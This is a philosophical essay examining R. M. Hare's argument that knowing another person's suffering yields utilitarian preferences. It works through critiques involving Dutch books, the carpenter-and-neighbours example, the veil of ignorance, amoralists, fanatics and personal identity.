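People refuse to endorse the sadist's preference because of what he wants, but hardly anyone thinks that a wish to be out of pain is corrupt in that way. The liberal may hope that the racist he will become loses every election, but he would still object to a plan to torture that racist. The panicking father does not want to burn, even if he has a stronger desire for his children to get out. The addict may want his future self to go without heroin and also want the pain of withdrawal to end, if it could be ended another way. Socrates can disregard his friends' opinion about hemlock, but his views on virtue give him no reason to be indifferent to the misery he would feel as one of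 them.

External preferences aren't a problem here either, because a wish for one's own pain to stop is a wish about one's own experience. The wish also doesn't usually depend on a mistake. A patient who shouts at the dentist to stop may misjudge what is good for his teeth, but he isn't wrong to dislike what he is feeling.

One of the two remaining objections comes from people who believe in harsh punishment. A judge might say that he would hate hard labour if he were a murderer, but that he now wants to be given hard labour in that case. Hare can reply that the judge also has the murderer's aversion to hard labour, but his belief in justice outweighs it. This reply is believable if the judge would gladly switch to a painless sentence that served justice equally well. If he thinks justice requires the murderer's pain itself, it is much harder to find any sign of the outweighed aversion.

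The other objection comes from someone who is merely indifferent. He says he would hate the prisoner's day if he were the prisoner, but he isn't, so he has no wishes about it. He does not think the prisoner's wish is corrupt or based on a mistake, but he hasn't adopted it, and pointing out that it is reasonable will not change that.

### A conceptual truth or a demand of rationality

Hare called conditional reflection a conceptual truth. If he is right, the indifferent man is impossible as described. Either the man has a wish he hasn't noticed, or he doesn't know what the prisoner's day would be like, at least in Hare's demanding sense of "know". Rabinowicz suggests that it might be better to treat the principle as a requirement of rationality, which applies to people who are ideally self-integrated and self-confident. On that reading, the indifferent man could know everything about the prisoner's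 day and be at fault in some other way, just as a person can know that smoking will kill him and irrationally keep smoking.

The reference to self-confidence helps with the sadist, because someone who has good reason to distrust what he would want in a certain state is not irrational if he declines to want it now. But this reading doesn't establish what Hare wanted to show, which is that full knowledge of suffering is always accompanied by the matching preference. It implies only that rationality requires the preference, and people often fail to meet such requirements.

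A demand of rationality also needs support. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a well-known argument for a similar principle about belief, called reflection. As Rabinowicz states it, a person who knows what she would believe in a hypothetical situation should now have an equally strong belief conditional on that situation. Van Fraassen showed that anyone who violates this principle is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together guarantee a loss.

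Here is how it might work. A gambler thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow. She knows that if it rains she will put the chance of a flood at 80%, but today she puts the chance of a flood, given rain, at only 50%. A bookmaker can exploit this in three steps:

1. Today he buys from her, for £50, a ticket that pays £100 if there is a flood. They agree to cancel the sale if it doesn't rain.
2. He also sells her, for £10, a ticket that pays £20 if it rains.
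3. If it does rain, he sells the flood ticket back to her for £80, which she now thinks is fair.

If it rains, she loses £30 on the flood ticket and gains £10 on the rain ticket, so she loses £20 overall whether or not there is a flood. If it stays dry, they cancel the flood sale and she loses the £10 she paid for the rain ticket. She loses money either way, although she thought each bet was fair when she made it.

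Her loss on a dry day comes from the second step, which works only because she thinks rain is possible. If she gave rain no chance, a ticket that pays £20 if it rains would be worth nothing to her. The bookmaker could still profit if it rained, but she would be certain that it wouldn't.

Rabinowicz once suggested that a similar argument might be available for preferences. He now thinks it fails for the cases Hare is interested in, because the probability that anyone will come to occupy exactly another person's position is zero. The commander will never be this prisoner, with the prisoner's body, past and character. So even if his present preferences conflict with those he would have as the prisoner, no bookmaker can use the mismatch to guarantee himself a profit. The commander might one day be captured and made to work on a railway himself, but he would still have his own toughness and beliefs,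 so a prudent concern about that possibility would not commit him to anything about the sick man's position.

This doesn't show that the indifferent man is reasonable, since people can be irrational in ways that never cost them money. People can also be exploitable without being irrational. Someone who knows that a certain drug would convince him he could fly should not now believe that he will be able to fly if he takes it, even though a bookmaker could profit from the difference between his beliefs before and after taking it. But without a Dutch book, those who think rationality requires conditional reflection about other people's positions need another argument for it.

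### Does "I" prescribe anything?

Rønnow-Rasmussen mainly criticizes Hare's own argument, the one about the word "I", for conflicting with Hare's earlier account of prescribing. Hare distinguished between telling someone *that* something is so and telling someone *to* do something. If I tell you that the door is shut when it is open, my statement is at fault, but if I tell you to shut it and you don't, what you did is at fault. On that account, prescribing is a kind of telling-to, even when people prescribe to themselves.

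An observer who puts himself in a sufferer's place thinks something like "If I were in that situation, I would want this to stop". Rønnow-Rasmussen points out that the observer is not prescribing, or telling anyone to do anything, when he thinks this. Hare had conceded the general point years before in an exchange with the American philosopher John Searle. Searle had noticed that people normally use "This is good" to commend something, but that they commend nothing by saying "If this is good, then ...". Hare agreed that a speaker who puts a prescriptive word into an if-sentence is not prescribing. For example, someone who says "If I ought to pay my taxes, I will pay them" is not prescribing, as he would be if he simply said "I ought to pay my taxes". So by Hare's own account, the observer can't be prescribing in supposing that he is the sufferer.

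Hare could give up the claim about prescribing and say only that nobody uses "I" correctly of a person without being motivated on that person's behalf. Rønnow-Rasmussen considers this too, and asks what would stop anyone from separating the two parts of the word's meaning and using "I" purely descriptively. Hare could hardly object, because he had made the same move himself. When other philosophers argued that certain descriptive words commit a speaker to certain attitudes, he answered that people can always start using an evaluative word in a purely descriptive way. The philosopher A. Phillips Griffiths made a similar criticism of "I" in 1983, when he thought that if using the word does imply concern, a speaker can easily withdraw the implication.

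Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks Hare is left asserting the principle of conditional reflection without explaining why it should be a truth about concepts, but he does not conclude that the principle is false.

The dentist example is also still useful, but as evidence for a different claim. Suppose the woman with the appointment gave up the word "I" and referred to herself with a new word that implied no concern for anyone. She would presumably dread tomorrow just as much, because her dread comes from caring about what happens to her and seems to have little to do with the word. So the example supports the claim that people care about the pain they expect to feel. That claim is nearly always true, but it leaves open whether people care in the same way about pain they would feel only if they were someone else.

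### Daskal's revision

Daskal tries to save part of Hare's argument by changing what the observer has to reflect. Hare applied conditional reflection to both preferences and prescriptions because he thought that prescriptions express preferences. Daskal separates the two. He is unsure whether the principle holds for preferences, because someone may be able to recognise what he would prefer in a certain position and decline to endorse it. The cases of the sadist and the liberal suggest that people can do this, though Hare thought it impossible.

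Daskal's restricted version is about moral prescriptions. Daskal uses "prescription" in a sense weak enough for everyone to accept, without Hare's strict link to action. Under this version, the observer should reflect what he would be inclined to prescribe in the other's position, provided he regards that inclination as well informed about what is valuable. Rabinowicz can therefore decline to reflect what he would prescribe as a sadist, and the liberal can decline to reflect what his brainwashed self would prescribe.

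The restriction can also work in the sufferer's favour. Daskal considers people who fail to recognise their own worth, perhaps because of how others have conditioned them. An observer may have to reflect prescriptions that give such people's interests more weight than they do themselves. If a prisoner has come to believe that his pain doesn't matter, an observer who knows better should not adopt that belief when forming a preference about being in the prisoner's place. On Hare's version, the observer's preference is only as strong as the prisoner's own, so the observer could care too little.

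Daskal thinks that this places important constraints on moral judgements and could form part of a larger argument for utilitarian conclusions, though he does not claim that it is enough to establish utilitarianism. But it is less able than Hare's principle to move someone like the commander. The commander might think that the prisoners disgraced themselves by surrendering, and that a man who says "You ought not to send me out" doesn't understand honour. He would then consider the man's prescription badly informed, and so see no need to reflect it. The principle would require him to reflect it only if he were wrong about values, and someone would have to persuade him of that by other means, whereas Hare had hoped that the facts about the man's suffering would be enough.

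The restricted version also appears to leave out sufferers who make no moral judgements. A baby with an earache wants the pain to stop but prescribes nothing to anyone. Hare's original principle would apply directly to the baby's wish, but he was unable to show that the principle was true.

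## From a preference about one's own case to a preference about the actual sufferer

If conditional reflection is true, Hare's motorist wants the bicycle left alone in the case where he is the cyclist. Hare thought this turned a conflict between two people into a conflict between the motorist's own wishes, which he could settle like any other.

Gale, in *Hare's Error*, quotes Hare working through the example from both sides. In the second version, the cyclist decides, and could stop the motorist. His own wish to leave the bicycle where it is is weaker than the wish he acquires by imagining himself as the motorist, so he too concludes that the motorist ought to move it. Hare expected the method to carry over easily to larger groups, which he said presented "less difficulty than at first appeared".

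### Wishes about different cases

The comparison with one person's conflicting wishes is misleading. Someone who owns both the bicycle and the car but has room for only one cannot have everything he wants, whereas the motorist can. The motorist wants to move the bicycle as things are, and he wants it left alone in the hypothetical case where he is the cyclist. Moving it satisfies the first wish without frustrating the second.

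Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem and credits it to earlier critics G. F. Schueler (1984) and Ingmar Persson (1989). According to Rønnow-Rasmussen, Michael McDermott had already made the point in 1983 about cases involving several people. The problem applies to suffering as well as to bicycles, since someone can want relief in the case where he is the victim and still want the actual victim to get none.

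Hare does have an answer when only two people are involved. Elstein (2013), in *Prescriptions and Universalizability*, a Cambridge thesis that defends Hare, argues that Schueler misread the argument, which runs as follows:

1. The motorist starts from the judgement "I ought to move the bicycle".
2. By universalizability, he must make the same judgement about the case where he is the cyclist. Since "ought" is prescriptive, he must therefore want the motorist to move the bicycle in that case too.
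3. By conditional reflection, he also wants the motorist not to move it in that case.
4. He now has two opposed preferences about a single case, and the stronger one wins.

This produces a conflict only because the motorist began with a judgement about what he *ought* to do. If he had merely wanted to park, step 2 would have had no judgement to apply to.

### The carpenter and two neighbours

The answer also breaks down when a third person is involved. Imagine a carpenter who wants to run a loud planing machine, with strength 4. His neighbours Ruth and Sam both have migraines and want the machine off, with strengths 3 and 2. (The numbers are the ones Rabinowicz gave to his teacher and two students.) If the carpenter fully knows how his neighbours feel, he has three preferences:

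- +4 for running the machine, as things are
- −3 against running it, in the case where he is Ruth
- −2 against running it, in the case where he is Sam

To judge that he ought to run the machine, the carpenter has to extend his own preference to the other two cases. His preference has strength 4, so it outweighs Ruth's 3 in the case where he is Ruth and Sam's 2 in the case where he is Sam. He can therefore sincerely prescribe that the machine run in all three cases, and it stays on. But 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so preference utilitarianism implies that he should turn it off.

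Ruth's and Sam's preferences are never added together, because the carpenter adopts each one for a different case. Fifty neighbours with migraines of strength 3 would do no better, since he would adopt their preferences one at a time. Persson showed this with an example of a motorist and two cyclists. Elstein adds that the preferences of people on the same side can't be combined either, so two people who want something can lose to one opponent whose preference is slightly stronger than each of theirs. This is a problem even for someone with no interest in utilitarianism, because the method was meant to give weight to everyone's suffering but lets the single strongest preference win however many people suffer as a result.

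Hare replied to Persson in 1989 that the carpenter could imagine occupying all three positions in turn within one possible world. That world might repeat itself after long intervals, with him as the carpenter in the first round, Ruth in the second and Sam in the third. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that this requires a controversial view of personal identity, because nothing physical or mental would connect the person in one round with the person in the next. His more serious objection is that the preferences wouldn't conflict, since a wish for noise in the first round is compatible with wishes for quiet in the second and third. But the carpenter is deciding about one afternoon on which all three people want different things at once.

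### Persson's veil of ignorance

Persson suggested that the gap could be filled with a veil of ignorance, a device made famous by the political philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. Having acquired his three preferences, the carpenter pretends not to know which of the three cases is the actual one. He treats them as equally likely and works out the expected value of running the machine:

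⅓ × 4 + ⅓ × (−3) + ⅓ × (−2) = −⅓

The result is negative, so he turns the machine off. Behind the veil, all three preferences go into one calculation, so fifty neighbours would count for more than two.

But the carpenter knows that he is the carpenter. Persson himself pointed out that rationality is supposed to require people to form their preferences using all the information they have, whereas the veil requires them to set some of it aside. Hare refused to rely on make-believe, and Rabinowicz agrees, arguing that someone who only pretends to accept the premises will not really accept the conclusion. Rabinowicz also doubts that the carpenter could manage the pretence, since the carpenter would have to deliberate about what to do while supposing that someone else might be the one doing it.

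The veil is a particularly awkward way to defend the claim that knowing about suffering is enough, because although the carpenter needs knowledge to acquire his neighbours' preferences, he turns off the machine only because he then ignores something else he knows.

### The smallest revision

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a repair in 1996 that involves no pretence. A moral judgement has to be the same for all three cases, but the carpenter's preferences differ between them. He must therefore make his preferences uniform while changing them as little as possible. The proposal is modelled on belief revision, in which a person who learns something surprising should give up no more of her earlier beliefs than the news requires.

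The carpenter starts from the preferences (+4, −3, −2) and has to end with (x, x, x), where x is the same number each time. To find the closest such set, Rabinowicz and Strömberg treat each set of preferences as a point in space and use the ordinary, or Euclidean, distance between points:

√[(4 − x)² + (−3 − x)² + (−2 − x)²]

If x is 0, the squares add up to 29. If x is −1, they add up to 30. The total is smallest, at 28⅔, when x is −⅓. That is the average of the three original preferences, and Rabinowicz and Strömberg proved that the average always gives the smallest distance. In every case, the carpenter ends with a weak preference for having the machine off. Since an average is negative whenever the sum is, he always reaches the utilitarian verdict.

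This match depends on using Euclidean distance. City-block distance adds up the sizes of the differences without squaring them, and another measure uses only the largest difference. The table gives the nearest uniform preference on each measure for three sets of starting preferences.

| Starting preferences | Euclidean | City-block | Largest difference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4, −3, −2 | −⅓ | −2 | +½ |
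| +6, 0, −3 | +1 | 0 | +1½ |
| +3, −2 | +½ | anything from −2 to +3 | +½ |

The second row, Rabinowicz's example, would fit an afternoon when the carpenter has an urgent order and Sam is away. The preferences add up to +3, so a utilitarian would run the machine. By the city-block measure, the carpenter should end up with no preference either way, however urgent his order became. When only two people are involved, city-block distance often gives no definite answer. In the original case, under the measure that uses only the largest difference, the machine stays on.

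The choice of Euclidean distance still needs a justification. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, and so favours results that don't depart much further from one person's preference than from another's. Rabinowicz sees this as a concern for fairness, which is foreign to utilitarianism, and admits he can't explain why this is the measure that yields the utilitarian answer. Elstein suggests that people already weigh their own conflicting wishes in proportion to their strength, so averaging extends a familiar practice to other people's wishes. That is a sensible reason for averaging if the carpenter should treat other people's wishes as he treats his own, but it doesn't show that he should.

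The principle of smallest change also needs support. Giving up a belief means giving up something one takes to be true, which is a reason not to do it needlessly. There seems to be no similar reason to keep a preference, unless preferences are really beliefs about what is valuable, a view Rabinowicz considers highly questionable. He suggests that large changes of preference may simply be harder to make. If that is the reason for the principle, a carpenter who found large changes easy would have no reason to make the smallest one.

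Finally, the distance must not favour the actual case over the two imagined ones. Rabinowicz and Strömberg take this requirement from the spirit of universalizability, but Gale argues that universalizability does not imply equal weighing, since it requires only that people treat like cases alike. A rule that gives triple weight to the preferences of anyone earning a living refers to no particular person, and the carpenter could apply it consistently to every case of this kind. His average would then be (12 − 3 − 2) ÷ 5 = +1.4, and the machine would stay on. Hare can answer, correctly, that conditional reflection gives the carpenter his neighbours' preferences at full strength, but this doesn't determine how much each preference should count when he decides what to prescribe for everyone.

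### Extending every preference at once

Elstein's repair is closer to Hare's original argument. Hare had the carpenter extend one preference at a time, starting with his own, whereas Elstein has him extend all three at once, each to every case. In the actual case, the carpenter then has a preference of strength 4 for running the machine, one of strength 3 against it from imagining Ruth's position, and one of strength 2 against it from imagining Sam's. These conflict because all three are about the same afternoon. He adds them up, gets −1, and turns the machine off.

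Conditional reflection gave the carpenter only a preference that the machine be off if he were Ruth. Elstein derives from this a preference about the actual Ruth, that the machine be off now, even though the carpenter is not her. Hare used universalizability to carry the agent's own judgement into the imagined case. Elstein reverses the direction, using it to carry the sufferer's preference from the imagined case into the actual one.

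The carpenter cannot hold both that he ought, all things considered, to run the machine and that he ought not to. So Elstein and Rabinowicz treat the extended preferences as *pro tanto* judgements, which count for or against an act but can be outweighed. Hare recognised rules of thumb with exceptions, but as far as Rabinowicz knows, Hare never considered moral judgements that still count when outweighed. Treating the preferences this way departs only slightly from Hare's theory.

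Rabinowicz raises a more serious difficulty. Universalizability applies to moral judgements, and the wish that the machine be off if I were Ruth is not a moral judgement, so it is unclear why the carpenter should extend it to any other case. Elstein answers that anyone who counts a preference towards an overall moral judgement is treating it as a moral reason, and that a moral reason in one case must be a reason in every case with the same general features.

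This is a good answer for a carpenter trying to work out what he ought to do, because it explains why he can't count his own preference as a reason and refuse to count the one he acquired from Ruth. But a carpenter who doesn't count any of his preferences as moral reasons has nothing to extend. The other repairs have the same limitation. Persson's veil gives the carpenter a motive to pretend that he might be Ruth only if he wants an impartial answer. He needs to make his preferences uniform, as Rabinowicz and Strömberg ask, only if he wants a judgement that covers all three cases. His three preferences are about three different cases, so they are already consistent.

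### The amoralist

If the carpenter is an amoralist, and so makes no moral judgements, he may know exactly what Ruth's migraine is like, want the machine off with strength 3 in the case where he is her, and still switch it on. Hare could find no contradiction in this. Lebon notes that Hare also left people a less drastic way out, which is to use moral words only to say that nothing is required. The carpenter can deny both that he ought to turn the machine off and that he ought to run it, and then do as he likes.

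Hare thought there were still prudential reasons to be moral. In *Moral Thinking* he argued that someone bringing up a child purely in the child's own interest would teach it moral dispositions, because the easiest way to seem honest and considerate is to be so. He didn't claim that every right act benefits the person who does it.

Lebon points out that each person would do best if everyone else were moral and he alone were selfish. Laws and other people's disapproval make this harder to get away with, and so does the carpenter's fondness for Ruth, if he has any. But laws have gaps, and a noise ordinance might make the carpenter turn off his machine in the evening but do nothing for Ruth in the middle of the day. More importantly, a carpenter who turns off the machine to avoid a fine or protect his reputation is responding to the fine or his reputation. He would do the same if the neighbours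 were only pretending to have migraines, as long as the council believed them.

Elstein wants a stronger reply than an appeal to prudence because he takes the shmoralising objection seriously. According to this objection, even if our concept of morality includes universalizability, someone could use a similar concept, "shmorality", that doesn't, and linguistic analysis couldn't show that this person was mistaken. Like Kant, Elstein therefore tries to derive universalizability from what it is to be an agent. If the carpenter thinks that his own wishes matter more because they are his, he must rely on some norm that makes that fact important. We can then ask what justifies that norm. Elstein argues that such questions stop at the most basic norms, and that these norms cannot depend on facts about who someone is. If he is right, everyone has the same fundamental reasons.

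If this works, the amoralist can't opt out just by giving up moral vocabulary. But an egoist could offer "everyone should look after himself" as his most basic norm. This norm names no one in particular, and it gives the carpenter no reason to turn off the machine. Elstein has to show that such a norm cannot be basic, which is a substantial claim about reasons and doesn't depend on what anyone knows about migraines. Even if he succeeds, the amoralist will be mistaken about reasons and may still have represented Ruth's suffering perfectly.

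### The fanatic

Hare's fanatic, unlike the amoralist, is willing to make moral judgments. Suppose the carpenter believes that honest work should never stop for anybody's comfort, and wants the machine running, with strength 4, whoever he turns out to be. If he is Ruth, his ideal counts for +4 and her preference for −3, so the total is +1. If he is Sam, the total is +2. He therefore wants the machine on in all three cases before he universalizes anything.

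Hare first conceded that argument could not persuade such a person, but he later tried to extend his argument to this case by treating an ideal as one more preference, with no weight beyond its strength. Counted once, the carpenter's ideal contributes 4 against his neighbours' 5, so he should turn the machine off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare considered it a kind of egoism to let one's own ideals override the more intense or more widespread desires of others.

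The fanatic will find this accusation strange, since he asks nothing of Ruth that he wouldn't accept in her place. He can also ask why his ideal should count only once when it concerns all three cases. The utilitarian can answer that only one person has the ideal. But that answer relies on a principle for adding up people's preferences, which goes beyond the requirement to prescribe the same thing for every similar case.

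An ideal of strength 6 would win even by Hare's method of counting, because 6 − 3 − 2 = +1. Hare thought that ideals this strong were possible but very unlikely. In support, Elstein says that the only plausible way to compare different people's preferences is to assume that each person's preferences, taken together, are as strong as anyone else's. A person whom a fanatic wants to imprison will have few wishes stronger than the wish to stay free, so the fanatic's ideal would have to be close to the most important thing in his life to outweigh it. Even then, Elstein argues, it could not justify harming more than one person. This argument is more reassuring about imprisonment than about migraines, because many people might rank avoiding a migraine well below their deepest convictions.

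Another worry is that a hundred fanatical carpenters who shared the ideal might together outweigh both neighbours. Elstein proposes restricting conditional reflection so that nobody has to take over another person's external preferences, such as wishes about how strangers live. Each fanatic would then have to weigh only his own ideal against the preferences of all the victims.

Elstein also thinks that the restriction gives the fanatic a reason to disregard even his own ideal. Other people, reasoning correctly, do not acquire the ideal when they imagine being him, so they are right to leave it out of their moral thinking. The fanatic then has to explain how his ideal can be a moral reason when he deliberates but not when they do. He cannot prescribe that people in every position treat it as a moral reason. This ingenious argument would trouble a fanatic who wanted to justify himself in universal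 terms, but not one who said that he just happens to care about work more than comfort.

Hare himself accepted in 1988 that the problem remained. He imagined a man who wants homosexuals imprisoned so much that he would accept prison for himself if he were one, even when he fully represents what prison would be like for them. Hare wrote of this man that "we cannot argue with him". So on Hare's account, someone can fully represent another person's suffering, acquire the matching preference for the case where he is the sufferer, and still want the suffering, on balance, to happen in both that case and the actual one.

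### The archangel

Ordinary people lack the time and knowledge to carry out Hare's method properly, and are tempted to cheat in their own favour. Hare imagined an archangel who could do it perfectly, a being with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. The "prole", at the other extreme, cannot reason in this way and relies on simple rules and dispositions. Real people have something of both. Importantly for this argument, the archangel is not partial to itself, or to its friends and family, as the online profile *R.M. Hare* emphasises.

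Suppose an archangel is watching the carpenter's street and knows what the afternoon is like for all three people. By conditional reflection, it prefers with strength 4 that the machine be on in the case where it is the carpenter, and with strengths 3 and 2 that the machine be off in the cases where it is Ruth or Sam. But the archangel is only an onlooker, and the noise does not bother it, so it may have no preference about the actual afternoon.

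If the archangel wanted to make a moral judgement, it would add the four preferences, 0, +4, −3 and −2, to get −1, and judge that the carpenter ought to turn the machine off. But a detached archangel seems to have no reason to make any judgement. McDermott's point about preferences that concern different cases applies fully here. Nothing the archangel wants in one case conflicts with anything it wants in another, so it has no conflict to settle. It could calculate the sum without caring about the result.

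Hare's answers to people who decline to judge are less effective against an archangel. One is that we come to moral philosophy already asking moral questions, and that if we go on asking them "we are stuck with those concepts" (quoted by Gale), but the detached archangel has not asked a moral question. The argument from prudence does no better, because it relies on the risk that other people will see through a pretence, and a being with superhuman powers need not fear being found out or depend on anyone's goodwill. Elstein's argument from agency might apply if the archangel were deciding what to do, but while it only watches, it has no decision to justify.

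Hare could reply that he described the archangel as impartial as well as knowledgeable. If impartiality means caring equally about everyone, the archangel will want the machine off, but it will want this because it cares, and Hare would have included that caring in his description. If impartiality means only having no favourites, the archangel could be impartial while caring about nobody.

The archangel is therefore a better test of whether knowledge suffices than the carpenter, who might have missed something about what a migraine is like. The archangel has missed nothing, and conditional reflection has given it every preference that full knowledge is supposed to bring, but these are all preferences about cases in which the archangel is someone else. To wish that Ruth's migraine would stop, it would also need to care about her or set out to make a moral judgment, unless the philosopher Zeno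 Vendler was right that the case in which the archangel is Ruth is just the actual case seen through her eyes.

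## Whether one can suppose oneself to be someone else

Hare's method assumes that the carpenter can suppose himself to be Ruth, not just to be in her circumstances. Coetzee illustrates the difference with an example from *Freedom and Reason*. A man wants to play jazz on his trumpet while his neighbour is listening to classical records. If he imagines himself next door with his own tastes, he finds the records unbearably boring and would be delighted to hear a trumpet. To put himself in his neighbour's shoes, he must take over "not just the shoes but also what they are sitting on", as Rabinowicz puts it, including his neighbour's taste in music.

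Hare also insisted that the trumpeter say what he thinks now, as himself, about a case in which he is in his neighbour's position. If we asked him only what he would say if he were his neighbour, he could answer that he would object, and then go on playing. Only an opinion he holds now can conflict with his present opinion that he ought to play. So the person in the imagined case must have all the neighbour's characteristics and still be the trumpeter, and several critics have doubted that anyone could be both.

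### Taylor's three kinds of imagining

Rønnow-Rasmussen finds the clearest statement of this doubt in C. C. W. Taylor's 1965 review of *Freedom and Reason*. Taylor distinguished three things that people might do when they imagine themselves in another person's position:

1. Imagine that they *are* the other person.
2. Imagine what they would feel themselves in the other person's situation, or in a similar one.
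3. Imagine what the other person feels.

A trumpeter who keeps his own tastes is doing the second, which is too little for Hare. Taylor thought that the third, imagining what the other person feels, is always logically possible, though it may be difficult in practice. But when the carpenter imagines what Ruth feels, he is thinking about Ruth and has not yet formed an opinion about anything happening to *him*. Hare therefore needs the first, imagining that one is the other person, which Taylor argued is impossible. Suppose Smith tries to imagine that he is Napoleon. To imagine a situation is to imagine that it obtains, but nothing would count as a situation in which Smith was Napoleon.

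Coetzee objects that the carpenter and the person he imagines being have different characteristics, so they cannot be the same person, and the wishes he attributes to himself in the imagined case are not really his own. But a difference in characteristics is not enough to show this, since the carpenter could start getting migraines and lose his love of work without becoming someone else. The objection is much stronger when he has to exchange *all* his characteristics for Ruth's, as Hare requires.

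Critics have disagreed about how different a person can suppose himself to be. Rønnow-Rasmussen cites Don Locke, who argued in 1968 that he could have been English but could not have been a wife. Locke concluded that a rule against Englishmen kissing one another when they score goals could apply to him in a hypothetical case, but a rule that wives should obey their husbands could not. Harry Silverstein went further in 1974. He thought it as unintelligible to imagine playing the role of someone with a very different background and desires as to imagine being an animal. If he was right, a camp commander could not do what Hare asks.

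### Playing the part of Napoleon

In "Imagination and the Self", an essay in *Problems of the Self*, Bernard Williams explained why it seems possible to suppose oneself to be someone else, even though it is not. He started from the common thought "I might have been somebody else". If my parents had emigrated when I was two, I would have had a different life, but it would still have been mine. Perhaps I could also have had different parents, or been born in a different century. Someone who keeps removing characteristics in this way ends up with a bare "I" that has no body, past or character, like the pure consciousness Descartes took himself to be.

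Williams thought that we could not use this bare "I" to make sense of the idea that I might have been Napoleon. The idea would have to be that there could have been a Napoleon exactly like the real one, except that he was me. But all I could contribute to this Napoleon is a centre of consciousness, which the real one already had. Williams recalled Leibniz's remark that a man who wished he were King of China was wishing only that he should cease to exist and that there should be a king in China.

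Williams traced the illusion to a confusion between two ways of imagining. People can imagine that something is different from how it is, and they can imagine *being* something. Someone who imagines being Napoleon might picture the desolation at Austerlitz, with his hand in his tunic, and think "I have conquered". This is much like acting a part, and the "I" stands for Napoleon. Only two people are involved, Napoleon and the person imagining him. The actor Charles Boyer could play Napoleon on film, but this does not help anyone understand what it would be for Boyer to have *been* Napoleon.

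If Williams is right, the commander can play the sick prisoner in his imagination as accurately as his knowledge allows, and may feel some of the man's exhaustion. But when he thinks, in the part, "Let me stay in camp", "me" stands for the prisoner, so the commander needn't share the wish. Playing a part can change what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that imagining what it was like to be Napoleon could be enough to make someone ambivalent about the outcome of Waterloo. But an actor can play a murderer without wanting anyone dead, and Hare needed a preference that anyone with full knowledge must have.

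### Names, pronouns and a stove

Hare replied to Taylor's objection by distinguishing names from the word "I". He said that a speaker who uses the name "Jones" ascribes to Jones whichever properties the speaker uses to identify him. "If Jones were in Smith's precise situation" may therefore be self-contradictory, since we may have to suppose that someone both has and lacks those properties. But when Jones says "If I were in Smith's precise situation", he ascribes no essential properties to himself, except perhaps that of being a person. Hare was not sure even of that exception, because a notice on a stove could read "I am hot" and everybody would understand that "I" referred to the stove.

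The notice shows that "I" can pick something out without describing it, but not that the thing picked out could have been something else. If someone moves the notice to a kettle, "I" will refer to the kettle, but the stove will not have become a kettle. The word "here" works similarly. It describes no particular place, so its meaning doesn't stop a speaker from supposing that here is Paris, but it doesn't follow that London could have been Paris. Vendler himself warned Hare not to confuse the claim that "I" has no descriptive content with the claim that it names a pure subject able to take on any role.

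Hare said he believed in neither Descartes's kind of self nor the kind that Hume had rejected. Yet in his 1988 replies he maintained that a world in which he was Napoleon would be a different world from this one, even though it had all the same general features. He also allowed that he could consider situations in which he was a stove, a mountain or a tree, but he saw no point in it, because he could not care what happened to him if he became such a thing. This keeps stoves out of his moral calculations, since they have no preferences, but it doesn't explain what it would take for a particular stove to be him.

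The only difference Hare offered between one "I" and another was that he cared whether this "I" suffered but might not care whether that one did. Rønnow-Rasmussen wanted to know the rational basis for caring in this way. Hare's account may also be circular. If the imagined prisoner counts as the commander only because the commander cares about him, then an indifferent commander hasn't yet supposed that he is the prisoner, and Hare can't use the supposition to explain why the commander must start to care.

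The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another doubt about Hare's claim that anyone who supposes himself to be Napoleon is logically bound to give some weight to Napoleon's wishes. If being Napoleon were a possible situation like any other, it is hard to see how logic could require any particular attitude to it. People can usually want whatever they like about a possible situation, including things that would be bad for them.

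### Vendler's change of perspective

Vendler agreed with Taylor that one person could not have been another. Velleman quotes him as saying in 1984 that when he imagined being Ronald Reagan, he could not be imagining that he and Reagan were identical, because this was "patently impossible". But Vendler thought that imagining being Reagan did not involve supposing that they were identical.

An earlier example of Vendler's, quoted by D'Ambrosio and Stoljar, helps explain what he thought it did involve. A man on a cliff is looking down at a rough sea. He can imagine being in the water and seeing the cliff above him. He can also imagine staying on the cliff and seeing his own scrawny body bob about in the foam. The sea and the swimmer are the same in both cases, and only the point of view differs.

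In his 1988 essay on Hare, Vendler applied this idea to other people. When he imagined being Fidel Castro, he wrote, "I do not touch the world: I merely switch perspectives on it." He held that the transcendental "I" moves from one perspective to another. It is an empty frame of consciousness, not a person, and could contain anybody's experiences. He told Hare that there is one situation with the same individuals in it, rather than two in which people have exchanged roles, and that the only difference is which of them is "I".

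Rabinowicz finds Vendler's view very attractive, and it would remove the No-Conflict Problem. On this view, the carpenter's three preferences are all about the same actual afternoon, so they do conflict. He can weigh them as he would any of his own conflicting wishes and turn the machine off, and the argument needs none of the repairs.

This would be a stronger result than Hare wanted. He used universalizability to get from the imagined case to the actual one, which is why he thought an amoralist could escape the argument by making no moral judgements. If the imagined case *is* the actual one, an amoralist who acquires Ruth's preference already wants her migraine to stop. So does the archangel, whose knowledge alone would produce this wish, without a moral judgement or prior concern for Ruth.

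### Rabinowicz's dilemma

But the carpenter still has to acquire Ruth's preference, and Rabinowicz argues that Vendler's view removes the reason to think he does. Conditional reflection expresses self-concern, the attitude of caring about oneself that any well-integrated person has. Self-concern extends to situations a person might be in, so it is plausible that he now has preferences about them. Rabinowicz asks whether this concern is for a definite person, such as the carpenter, or for the transcendental "I", which could be anybody.

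If the carpenter's concern is for the carpenter, it does not extend to what he imagines from Ruth's perspective, because none of that happens to him. He can imagine the afternoon as she experiences it, including her migraine, without adopting her wish. Their preferences are then about the same situation but still belong to two people, so he has only his own and nothing to weigh it against.

Suppose instead that Vendler is wrong, and that when the carpenter imagines himself in Ruth's position, he is considering a different situation in which he suffers. His self-concern can then extend to that situation, so he may well acquire a preference about it. But a preference about a different situation doesn't conflict with what he wants this afternoon, so the No-Conflict Problem returns. The same is true if, less radically, he imagines only that he himself has migraines like Ruth's and lives next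 door to someone else's machine.

Hare therefore cannot combine the two views to get the advantages of both. Rabinowicz thinks the difficulty about self-concern may be more serious than the No-Conflict Problem, which has at least some promising repairs.

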